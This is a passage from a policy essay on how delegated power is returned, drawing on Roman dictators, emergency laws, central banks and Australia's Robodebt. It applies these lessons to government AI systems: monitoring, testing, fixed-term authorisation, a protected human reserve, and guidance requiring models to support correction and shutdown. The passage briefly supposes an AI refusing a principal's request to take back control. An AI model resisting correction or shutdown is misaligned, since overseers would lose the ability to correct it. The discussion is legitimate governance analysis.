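| While she is on the benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
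| Apparent overpayment in 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $5,850, which Robodebt's 10% penalty would have raised to $6,435. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia made the obvious point that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, so averages often misstate their income.

The department had matched tax data before, but only to find files worth checking. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, called the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that recipients now had to disprove debts going back up to five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips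 for six months (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The department's letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number.

By late January 2017 the online system had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. Officials had reason to expect this, because only about 40% of people had made contact during trials in 2015. The system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff.

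The government had legal warnings from the start. In 2014 lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, received a memorandum saying that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached the Cabinet weeks later said that no new legislation was needed, and did not mention averaging. The commission found that Morrison had allowed the Cabinet to be misled. He denies this.

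Several bodies could have stopped the scheme afterwards. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly set aside debts because an average does not prove what someone earned. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging. The decisions were unpublished, so other recipients could not cite them. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but left legality out of his report, and ministers then used the report as evidence that the scheme was lawful. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had the draft finalised. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General gave similar advice and a recipient's court case forced the government to concede.

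According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It has since refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. A first settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. The judge who approved it saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known that the scheme was unlawful. The commission then uncovered thousands of new documents, and in June 2026 another judge approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. He thought there was a strong case that the scheme's unlawfulness was known or recklessly ignored, especially from 2017, but no court has tried that claim. The new settlement also covers some people who became ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone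 close to them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. Agencies would have to explain these decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review and publish their algorithms for experts to examine. The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In April 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that the framework still did not exist.

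Robodebt used no AI, and its central step was division. A rule that only bars machines from making discretionary decisions would not have stopped it, because calculating a debt seems to involve no discretion. Germany's other condition, that a legal provision must permit the automation, might have helped. Ministers would have had to ask parliament to let them estimate people's past income, and the commission was sure such a bill would have met opposition.

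### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Most of these laws rely on a person who can step in, and evidence on how well this works is mixed. In 2014 Poland began using a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues, reported that clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

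As with the phone charge, the low rate alone does not prove that the clerks were careless. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided more direct evidence of whether reviewers notice a machine's mistakes. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and the fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the system could require a supervisor's approval.

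The staff in Allegheny had other information, including what the caller had said and the family's records, so they could form their own view of a case and see when a score did not fit. Polish clerks were short of time and worried about having to justify a change to their superiors.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer probably go too far when they write that most people overestimate algorithms and trust them blindly, a tendency called automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. But the cases were hypothetical, and participants had no real claimants waiting for decisions.

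Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system and to blame the reviewer when it fails. Allegheny shows that oversight does not have to fail, but it also suggests that a legal right to human review is worth little unless the reviewer has independent information, time and permission to disagree.

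### Who decides in late 2026

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and said it would make tenders free of corruption. The title gave Diella no legal power to award contracts. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system.

A year later, AI had barely entered the process. In October 2026 the economy minister said that procurement would start using AI that autumn, the Albanian broadcaster Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported. In November Rama presented a new purchasing system in which technology will support every step but people will make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government announcement. Yet he also wants procurement to run entirely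 through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*. For now, officials still legally decide who gets a contract.

A system that cannot take bribes may still benefit people who do. The agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays the findings of the investigative journalism network of that name.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used it for an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel reportedly told staff that the rules only needed to be "good enough". The official named in the statute still makes the rule, and the model has no authority to issue one. The agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and give its reasons. A court can strike down a rule if those reasons are inadequate.

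An official who signs such a draft unread is in much the same position as the housing minister in *Lavender*, but it would be hard to prove that the official had not read it. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), American courts have usually refused to question officials about how they reached a decision, so a challenger would have to find evidence in the rule itself, such as a comment that the agency failed to answer.

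Australia may be moving furthest away from human decision-making. Chaney writes that new tools in aged care and disability support leave people little ability to override a program's decisions. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) says that even a tribunal cannot give someone who appeals a human decision. According to the piece, a reviewer who thinks the result is wrong can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again.

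## What the eight cases share and where they differ

A tribunal that can only send a case back to the software can review the software's decision but cannot decide the case itself. Reviewing a delegate's work and ending its role are separate powers, and several principals in the eight cases kept only one. The table compares the cases on the same five questions.

| Case | Power transferred | Duration | Who could review it | Who could end it | Could the principal still do the job? |
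|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship to 202 BC | Command for one stated task | Until the task was done, by tradition six months at most | Disputed, perhaps the tribunes | The dictator, though officials could stop cooperating | Yes, other officials kept their posts |
| Enabling Act of 1933 | Lawmaking, even against the constitution | Four years, then renewed | Judges, who did not object | The Reichstag on paper, nobody in practice | No, once Hitler chose the deputies |
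| US rulemaking statutes | Rules within an intelligible principle | Usually no limit | Courts | Congress, subject to the President's veto | In part, since Congress cannot write every detail |
| Powers with a legislative veto | Reorganisation, deportation, emergencies | Usually no limit | Congress and courts | One or both houses until 1983, then as in the row above | Mostly |
| Powers with a sunset clause | Surveillance and emergency powers | To a set date, often renewed | Courts, oversight boards, legislators | The legislature, by not renewing | Yes for Britain's pandemic powers, doubtful for Section 702 |
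| Central banks | Interest rates, sometimes the target too | No limit | Legislators and outside economists | The legislature, or all member states for the euro | Yes, but with less credibility |
| Gold, currency boards, fiscal rules | Almost no discretion, since a rule replaces the choice | No limit | Creditors, holders of notes, sometimes courts | The government or legislature, at a price | Yes in London in 1931, at ruinous cost in Argentina |
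| Automated decisions | Calculation on paper, often judgement in practice | Usually no limit | Tribunals, courts, ombudsmen | Ministers or parliament | Doubtful where trained staff have left |

The length of the term is a poor guide to whether power was returned. The Enabling Act had a firm end date, while historians doubt that most Roman dictators had one. Who could end the transfer mattered more. Hitler and Sulla kept their power because they controlled the people who were supposed to take it back.

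But a legal right to stop was not enough either. Argentina's government could have dropped its currency rule at any time, but it kept the rule for years because dropping it would have ruined borrowers. Australian ministers could also have stopped Robodebt, but they continued it for years despite repeated legal warnings.

Delegated power can also be too easy to take back, which is why governments made central banks hard to override. Making it hard to take back seems tolerable when outsiders can measure the result, as they can with inflation, and the delegate cannot enlarge its own job. Central banks have met the second condition less clearly since they began buying bonds on a vast scale.

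### Six safeguards

A limit on scope works best when other people can see the delegate cross it. Rome announced a dictator's task when it appointed him, so Manius Valerius's rivals would almost certainly have noticed if he had used a military commission to settle a class struggle. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act also had limits, but the public could not see how the government interpreted them until the Snowden leak.

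Germany offers the clearest comparison on time limits. The enabling act of December 1923 ended on schedule under a freely elected parliament, while the act of 1933 came up for renewal before deputies whom Hitler had picked. Time limits can also cause problems when nobody is abusing power. Kentucky's governor now has thirty days to respond to a disaster unless the legislature extends the emergency. Schwab (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether part-time legislators will return in time to extend it, since federal aid would stall if they didn't.

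Rome also separated the person who declared the need from the person who gained the power, and this separation held as long as the Senate and consuls could act freely. Many modern constitutions try to get the same effect by requiring parliament to confirm an emergency. For this to work, the body that approves the emergency has to be able to meet without the government's permission. Serbia's constitution requires parliament's confirmation, but in March 2020 the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that parliament could not meet (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2021, *This time is different?*).

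Outside review stopped President Trump's emergency tariffs but not Robodebt. The Supreme Court's ruling covered every tariff imposed under the same statute, while each Australian tribunal decision corrected only one person's debt. Reviewers also need to be independent and willing to use their independence. The constitutions of Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia all keep constitutional courts working during emergencies, but Gárdos-Orosz's *Constitutional Courts in States of Emergency* found that the courts' performance varied considerably.

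In June 2020 both houses of Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the governor's pandemic emergency, but he claimed the right to veto the resolution because of unclear wording in the statute, according to Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022). The state's supreme court agreed with him. In May 2021 voters amended the constitution to let the legislature end an emergency without the governor's consent, and the legislature ended this one the next month. Congress still has no such power. It ended the national Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 only because President Biden signed the resolution, and he had already planned to end the emergency a month later. CEPR (2023), a Washington research centre, opposed ending it at all.

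The Enabling Act of 1933 protected the Reichstag's existence but not its freedom, and that safeguard failed. Germany's present constitution puts certain principles beyond amendment, and a court can enforce them. This protection has held so far, but it has not faced a serious attack.

### Emergencies across many countries

Eight cases cannot show how often emergency powers damage a democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) covers sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and finds that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's article on an earlier version of the study, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), gives an estimate of 59%. For that version, they used ratings from more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 episodes of decline, matched these with records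 of declared emergencies, and allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality. Democracy collapsed in 86% of the serious declines that coincided with an emergency.

The 75% is a relative increase. If two democracies in a hundred would normally begin to decline in a given year, 3.5 in a hundred would do so under an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

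The finding also doesn't prove that emergency powers cause the decline. A violent crisis may produce both, and a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found that in established democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies were associated with democratic decline when they were declared over domestic events that people had caused, but not over natural disasters. If emergency powers were enough to cause decline, emergencies declared over floods should lead to it too. Political conflict probably causes part of the harm itself, or gives leaders a better excuse. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively reaches a similar conclusion about terrorism, which seems to hurt democracy more through the growth of a repressive state and populist politics than through emergency powers.

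In their chapter *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored the emergency rules in 351 past and present constitutions on six points, from 0 for the tightest limits to 1 for none. Three points cover how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must approve it and what counts as one. The other three cover the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights or censoring the press.

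Some safeguards have spread. By 2017, 36% of the constitutions surveyed limited an emergency's length and made extensions depend on the legislature, up from 19% in 1979. About 15% of emergency provisions banned dissolving the legislature, which none had done before 1950. But 81% of countries with such provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59% in 1950. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score on the index, 0.31, so the text alone is a poor guide to how a government will behave. The index also leaves out statutes and customs, on which the American and Roman systems mostly depend.

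Still, the text makes some difference. Bjørnskov and Voigt found in earlier work that governments declare more emergencies where the constitution makes it easier. They also found that natural disasters kill more people where the constitution gives the executive greater emergency powers, even after controlling for the number of people affected. They suspect that governments use the powers for their own advantage. Countries that give the executive such powers may also be worse at disaster relief for other reasons, so I'd treat the link with deaths as a warning rather than a measured effect of the powers.

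Governments also break the rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 declared emergencies unlawful, about 13%. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, ignored the constitution while it lasted, or prolonged it beyond the legal limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, so did countries where a second chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because a stricter procedure gives a government more to evade. For the pandemic, however, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found unlawful emergencies substantially more likely among democracies.

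### Rossiter's criteria

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), Clinton Rossiter drew on Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States to argue that a democracy in mortal danger needs temporary dictatorial powers. According to Dean's *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency* (2002), Rossiter thought the greatest danger was that these powers would remain after the crisis. Rossiter therefore proposed eleven criteria, which the table condenses.

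| Rossiter's criterion | What the cases suggest |
|---|---|
| Begin only if the state's survival requires it | Weak protection, since Sulla and Hitler both claimed necessity |
| Those who will hold the power must not decide to begin | Strongly supported by Rome |
| Provide for the end at the beginning | Useful, but the Enabling Act did so too |
| Follow legal forms | Weak alone, since Hitler valued legal forms |
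| Go no further than the crisis requires | Needs an outside judge, as with Germany's debt brake |
| Make no permanent changes | Supported by Sulla's rewriting of the constitution |
| Include all groups that support the constitution | Doubtful, since conservative ministers did not restrain Hitler |
| Keep someone answerable for every act | Supported by Robodebt, where this failed |
| Those who hold the power must not decide when it ends | Supported by US emergencies, though Roman dictators chose when to resign |
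| End when the crisis ends | Supported, but somebody must judge when that is |
| Restore earlier conditions as fully as possible | Supported, but harder after long use |

The criteria about who starts and ends an emergency have the most support. Rome is only a partial exception, because officials and soldiers expected a dictator to leave office.

Rossiter's list is less useful for a central bank or a benefit office, because their delegations aren't tied to a crisis that will end. The list also omits fallback capacity. A wartime government can usually return work to the officials who did it a few years earlier, but an office that permanently automates its work may have no one left to take it over.

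### Whether written limits restrain anyone

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who also reject the nondelegation doctrine, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law does little to restrain a modern president. Legislators and judges know less than the executive and act more slowly, so in a crisis they usually defer to it. Posner and Vermeule think most of the restraint that lawyers attribute to statutes comes instead from elections, public opinion and a president's need to be believed.

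The National Emergencies Act gives them good evidence. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not rest on the separate law for economic emergencies, and each responded to a sudden event. The act allowed far more, and its text had not changed when President Trump used it for the border wall in 2019, so earlier presidents had apparently restrained themselves.

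The usual reply is that a written limit helps a ruler's opponents act together. Barry Weingast developed the idea in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). Suppose a governor stays in emergency rule too long, which costs each of two parties 3. Either party can resist at a cost of 1, but they succeed only if both do. If q is the chance that the other party will resist, resisting is worthwhile when:

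3q > 1, or q > 1/3

If the law allows emergency rule "as long as necessary", each party may doubt that the other will see a violation. With a thirty-day limit, both know on the thirty-first day that the ruler has broken it, so q may rise above a third without anyone becoming braver or more principled. The Centre Party's deputies needed a signal like this in 1933, because each was waiting to see what the others would do.

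This explains both why clear limits tend to work better than vague ones and when clarity is useless. Romans could see that Sulla's dictatorship broke with custom, but his army made joint resistance hopeless.

Pennsylvania is hard for the sceptics to explain. The governor and the legislative majority were the same in 2021 as in 2020, but a constitutional amendment changed which of them won. Politics also helped, because the pandemic had eased and voters had just backed the legislature. Law and politics are hard to separate in the tariff case too. Posner and Vermeule could say that Trump dropped the tariffs because he would have lost too much support by defying the Court, but he would have lost that support largely because a court had ruled against him. The sceptics' argument is strongest where a limit is vague or nobody outside the executive can enforce it.

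### The delegations nobody remembers

In 1787 an opponent of the US Constitution, writing as "Brutus", warned that people who part with power "can seldom or never resume it again but by force" (in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Brutus No. 1 Excerpts Annotated*). He was right that many instances could be produced, but people remember Caesar better than the dozens of dictators who gave up power, and the Enabling Act of 1933 better than the two of 1923.

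This affects judgements about safeguards as well as danger. Suppose a hundred temporary grants of power have an end date and a hundred do not, and that five of those with end dates and fifteen of those without turn out badly. Someone who knows only about the twenty that turned out badly will see that five had end dates and may conclude that end dates don't work, even though in this example the grants with end dates turned out badly a third as often.

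The larger datasets partly correct for this. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024) examined 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries very quickly regained their earlier protection of civil liberties. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power, and some countries may never have recovered. American governors also let many pandemic emergencies lapse without much notice. By the end of February 2022, orders remained active in only 25 states (Ballotpedia, *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states*, 2022).

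Counting declarations introduces its own bias, because governments often use emergency measures without declaring an emergency, according to a report by the International Law Association. During the pandemic, Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees instead of declaring an emergency. India's government imposed a national lockdown by executive decree, without involving parliament, and a dataset of declared emergencies would not include it.

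## Which safeguards could work for delegation to AI

Almost all the safeguards in the eight cases were designed for human delegates, who retire, quarrel with one another and worry about what will happen to them after they leave office. AI systems do none of these things, so some of the old safeguards work less well on them, but a few new ones become possible.

### What changes when the delegate is an AI

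A US President leaves office after four or eight years, and Congress has its best chance to cancel his regulations when he goes. An AI system doesn't age and needs no successor, so the principal may never reach a natural moment to reconsider. The delegate can also change without the principal's approval, because a supplier may replace the model behind a service overnight and keep the product's name. A statute could deal with both problems by authorising one version for a fixed term and requiring new approval for any major update.

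If copies of one AI system decide every claim, a single mistake recurs in every similar case, as income averaging did in Robodebt, whereas an office of 600 caseworkers makes many different mistakes. Copying also removes a check on unlawful orders, which used to need the cooperation of many people, because a government that ran its police, tax office and prisons on copies of one model would need only that model to comply.

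Periodic review is less effective when decisions are made quickly. An agency that decides a million claims a year makes about 2,700 decisions a day, so a committee that meets monthly could discover a fault more than 80,000 decisions late. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a parliament that checks such systems once a session is only reviewing the past. They want continuous monitoring, in which software picks out the decisions that need human judgement. People would then see only what the software selects, so they should also check some decisions at random.

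The threat of dismissal or prison has no obvious effect on software, but it still works on the people who supply and run the software if the law makes one of them responsible. Otherwise the supplier can blame the agency's instructions and the agency can blame the supplier's model.

Some safeguards are easier to apply to AI than to people. An agency can test a system on last year's claims before it decides a real one, keep a full record of what it does, and alter it. The Romans could not test Sulla in simulated crises before making him dictator. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. A biased judge may never change, but an engineer who finds a fault in a system can fix it in every copy.

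These are real advantages, but testing helps only if the system behaves the same way after the test. Someone also has to want to correct the system, and for years the people running Robodebt did not.

### Who would resist taking the power back

An obedient AI would stop when the right person told it to, so it would not block the return of delegated power as a President can with a veto. But other people would have reasons to keep it running. The supplier would lose a contract, and it might hold the agency's records in a format that nobody else can use. The officials who introduced the system would have to explain the backlog after it was shut down. Claimants who were used to a decision within a minute would reasonably object to waiting a month. Borrowers in Argentina had a similar stake in keeping its currency rule.

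Obedience isn't guaranteed either. AI companies have to train for it, and OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

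Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He reports that a new section requires models to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and to report signs that oversight is failing. Models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, which would make testing more informative. They also should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act, a rule similar to the limit on delegation in the London dockers' case.

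Mowshowitz reads this guidance as telling a model to warn people who are about to make a mistake but not to substitute its own judgement for theirs. If the retired teacher asked an AI to take permanent control of her savings, it would therefore probably warn her and then comply. If she later wanted the money back, the AI should not refuse on the ground that she would regret it, because OpenAI tells models not to treat a prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision already made. Her original instruction to ignore such requests is a stronger reason to refuse, because she did make that decision, but the duty to support correction and shutdown suggests that the AI should still return the money. If so, the guidance does more to help people recover a power than to stop them giving it away.

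A government should still not rely on OpenAI's document alone. OpenAI writes it and limits what instructions developers and users can give, so an agency that uses the model ranks below OpenAI in the chain of command. The company has just revised its rules and can do so again without asking the agency. The document also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but doesn't show that they always behave that way.

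### Reasons, comments and signatures

Caputo asks when people should let AI systems help govern AI itself, for example by proposing how dangerous a model must look before it needs a full safety evaluation. Caputo draws on American administrative law because agencies, like advanced AI, know more about their subject than the legislators and judges who supervise them, and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo would therefore give an AI a specific, limited purpose and require it to give reasons and take account of public comments. A person would approve its most important proposals.

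The duty to give reasons lets a judge supervise an agency without understanding all the science. The judge can check whether officials considered the evidence, and whether the reasons they give are the ones they acted on. Caputo thinks such a duty could work even better for AI, because researchers can study a model's internal workings and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Courts can rarely look that closely at how an official reached a decision.

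A fluent AI system can write a plausible justification for almost any result, but a reviewer can test the stated reason by changing the facts. If the system refuses a claim because the claimant has too much in savings, it should grant an otherwise identical claim without the savings. A reviewer can repeat this test on a machine thousands of times at almost no cost, but can't run it properly on a caseworker, who would remember the file.

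Public comments help most before a system starts work, and are less useful once the agency has signed a contract and dismissed its staff. People affected by a rule often know things that its designers don't. For example, anyone who had lived on casual work could have told the Australian government what was wrong with averaging income.

Human sign-off has a poor record where an official has to sign everything. Caputo has a better suggestion for AI companies. If a system allocates the people who probe a company's models for weaknesses, a person would approve only "huge shifts" in the allocation. Someone who receives ten such proposals a year can study each one.

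The company would then have to define a huge shift carefully. If only changes above 10% need approval, five successive 8% increases would raise a budget by 47% without anyone's approval. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since a person last approved the allocation.

Caputo calls these ideas preliminary. They mostly govern how a delegate makes decisions, so a principal could adopt all of them and still be unable to do without the delegate.

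### Decisions that stay with people

Engin and colleagues go further and propose a non-delegable core, a set of decisions that governments may not hand to a machine however capable it is. A decision belongs in the core if it determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs a moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum proposed something similar in the 1970s because he thought that computers lacked compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues don't rely on any such defect. Their argument runs as follows:

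1. Authority over people is legitimate only if others can punish, remove or overrule whoever uses it.
2. Engineers can record and inspect everything a machine does, but the machine cannot bear responsibility for it.
3. For the gravest decisions, then, a responsible person must take part in the act of deciding. Reviewing the results afterwards is not enough.

Engin and colleagues also explain why the core will come under pressure. As a system improves, people have less reason to second-guess it and begin to defer to it, which they call "delegation by another name". Further technical progress makes the problem worse, so they think only institutions can solve it.

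Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people remain responsible because they wrote the machine's rules. Engin and colleagues reply that decisions in the core are the ones written rules cannot settle in advance. The second is that another AI could check the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain but still leaves no person at the end of it. The objection they take most seriously is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say that it improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

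The reply about written rules is not entirely convincing. A statute could make a minister answer to Parliament for a machine's decisions, as the Carltona principle already does for officials' decisions. A better reason to require a person's presence is that they may notice something wrong and refuse to go on. That works only if the person has time and independent information, as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County did.

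The proposed core is also too large. Engin and colleagues include "a single welfare determination" as an example. If they mean every such decision, a benefit office could not automate simple arithmetic. Yet they say that a state fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially help people. They leave the exact boundary in each field to later work. A legislature would do better to list a few specific decisions, because officials can dispute whether a power is "coercive".

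Engin and colleagues also apply the idea to patterns that can't be seen in any single decision. Suppose a benefit system underpays 100,000 casual workers by $5 a fortnight. Hardly anyone will appeal over $5, but together the workers lose $13 million a year. The safeguard here is an institution that monitors the whole pattern and has the power to correct it.

### Nuclear weapons and military AI

Governments already treat the use of nuclear weapons as a decision that should not be delegated to AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of it. The US government had already gone further in its 2022 nuclear review, promising human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out that decision. The broader promise matters because a president who has ten minutes to respond to a machine's warning still makes the decision but can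 check very little.

The commitment is easy to state because the decision is rare and unmistakable, and a few named people make it. Ordinary military decisions are much harder to reserve for humans. US policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not mean a person has to approve each target.

In its account of talks with President Trump in September 2026, China called for AI to stay "always under human control" (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Both governments published nearly identical texts setting up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

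After the two presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

One of Bessent's two statements covers every decision, and the other covers only major ones, which nobody has defined. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". An officer who approves 500 targets in an hour is involved in every strike but has about seven seconds to consider each. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It may still be a useful start, because the two governments now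 have a channel through which they could agree on definitions. Until they do, neither could easily show that the other had broken the understanding.

### An office with a million claims

The cost of safeguards is easier to judge in a civilian office. Suppose an agency decides 1,000,000 claims a year and each takes an hour. A caseworker works 1,600 hours a year, so the agency needs 625 caseworkers. It then hands the claims to an AI system under a law that expires after three years, and keeps 60 caseworkers for emergencies.

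On the day the law expires, those 60 people can handle 96,000 claims a year, or 9.6% of the total. Legislators are legally free to vote against renewal, but almost none will dare to, because more than 17,000 people a week would then join a queue that hardly moves.

The agency could redesign the delegation using the six safeguards from the historical cases. The figures below are invented and assume that every claim takes one hour, the average, although difficult claims would take longer.

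| Safeguard | How the office applies it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | The system calculates entitlements, and people decide 40,000 hardship requests | 25 caseworkers |
| Time limit | The law lapses after three years unless legislators renew it, followed by a one-year wind-down. People decide 120,000 randomly chosen claims to stay in practice | 75 caseworkers, and slower decisions for those claimants |
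| Separating need from gain | A body independent of the agency and the supplier reports on whether the office still needs the system | The body's budget, and a few months before each vote |
| Outside review | Independent reviewers decide 16,000 claims again and can order the agency to correct all similar ones | 10 reviewers |
| Ending without the delegate's consent | The legislature can stop the system by itself. The agency owns its records and switches the system off for one week a year | A dearer contract, and about 15,400 late decisions |
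| Protected core | Only people may impose fraud penalties or end all of someone's support, in 40,000 cases | 25 caseworkers |

The agency now employs 125 caseworkers, and there are 10 outside reviewers. Together that is 75 more people than in the original plan. The state still saves 490 posts, about 87% of the 565 it would have saved under that plan.

Even so, 125 people can handle only 20% of the claims. A no vote is possible because they can train others during the wind-down, while the system keeps deciding routine cases. Suppose each experienced caseworker can train two recruits in six months, and the recruits can then train others.

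| Caseworkers at expiry | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 180 | 540 | 625 |
| 125 | 375 | 625 | 625 |

An office that starts with a reserve of 125 caseworkers is fully staffed by the time the system stops, but one that starts with 60 is still 85 short. A real office would take longer to reach full staffing, because trainers would also have claims to decide and some recruits would leave. Legislators can still use the calculation to set the size of the reserve and the length of the wind-down together. A smaller reserve needs a longer wind-down, which gives the supplier more time to lobby.

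The caseworkers must decide their randomly assigned claims without seeing the system's answer, or they will only get practice in agreeing with it. Their decisions also give the independent body the ongoing comparison between people and the system that it needs for its report.

The 16,000 reviews give a good estimate of the system's overall error rate. If it errs in 2% of cases, the estimate should be within about a quarter of a percentage point of that figure. The reviews are much less reliable for finding rare faults. A mistake that affects one claim in 10,000 harms 100 people a year, and there is about a 20% chance that none of them will be in the sample. So claimants also need an easy way to complain, and when a complaint succeeds, the agency should search for similar cases.

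The reserve would be hard to protect from budget cuts, since its members would do work that a machine could do more cheaply. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes protected budgets that only a supermajority could change, and accepts the waste in order to keep people able to govern. In its simulations, human capacity is irreversibly lost after 15 to 20 years. Milder remedies, such as rights to contest decisions, delay that loss to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast, but the worry about budgets is sound without them.

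A simpler protection would copy the 1986 law on Washington's airports, under which a power lapsed if the check on it failed. The system's authority to decide claims would end automatically if the number of practising caseworkers fell below 125. A finance minister who cut the reserve of caseworkers below that number would then also lose the larger saving from using the system.

### AI advice at renewal

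Before voting on renewal, many legislators will ask an AI for advice. They may ask the system up for renewal, since it has the most information about the claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI can be. Members of the British public rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate trial, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

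Most of AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers then limited AI to human speed and length, and gave the debaters coaching that included practice against it, AI's lead disappeared.

The result suggests a rule for renewals that would be easy to adopt. The system may supply data, but the arguments for and against keeping it have the same page limit, and legislators read both at leisure instead of discussing them with the system. The experiment did not test this rule, so it would need its own trial.

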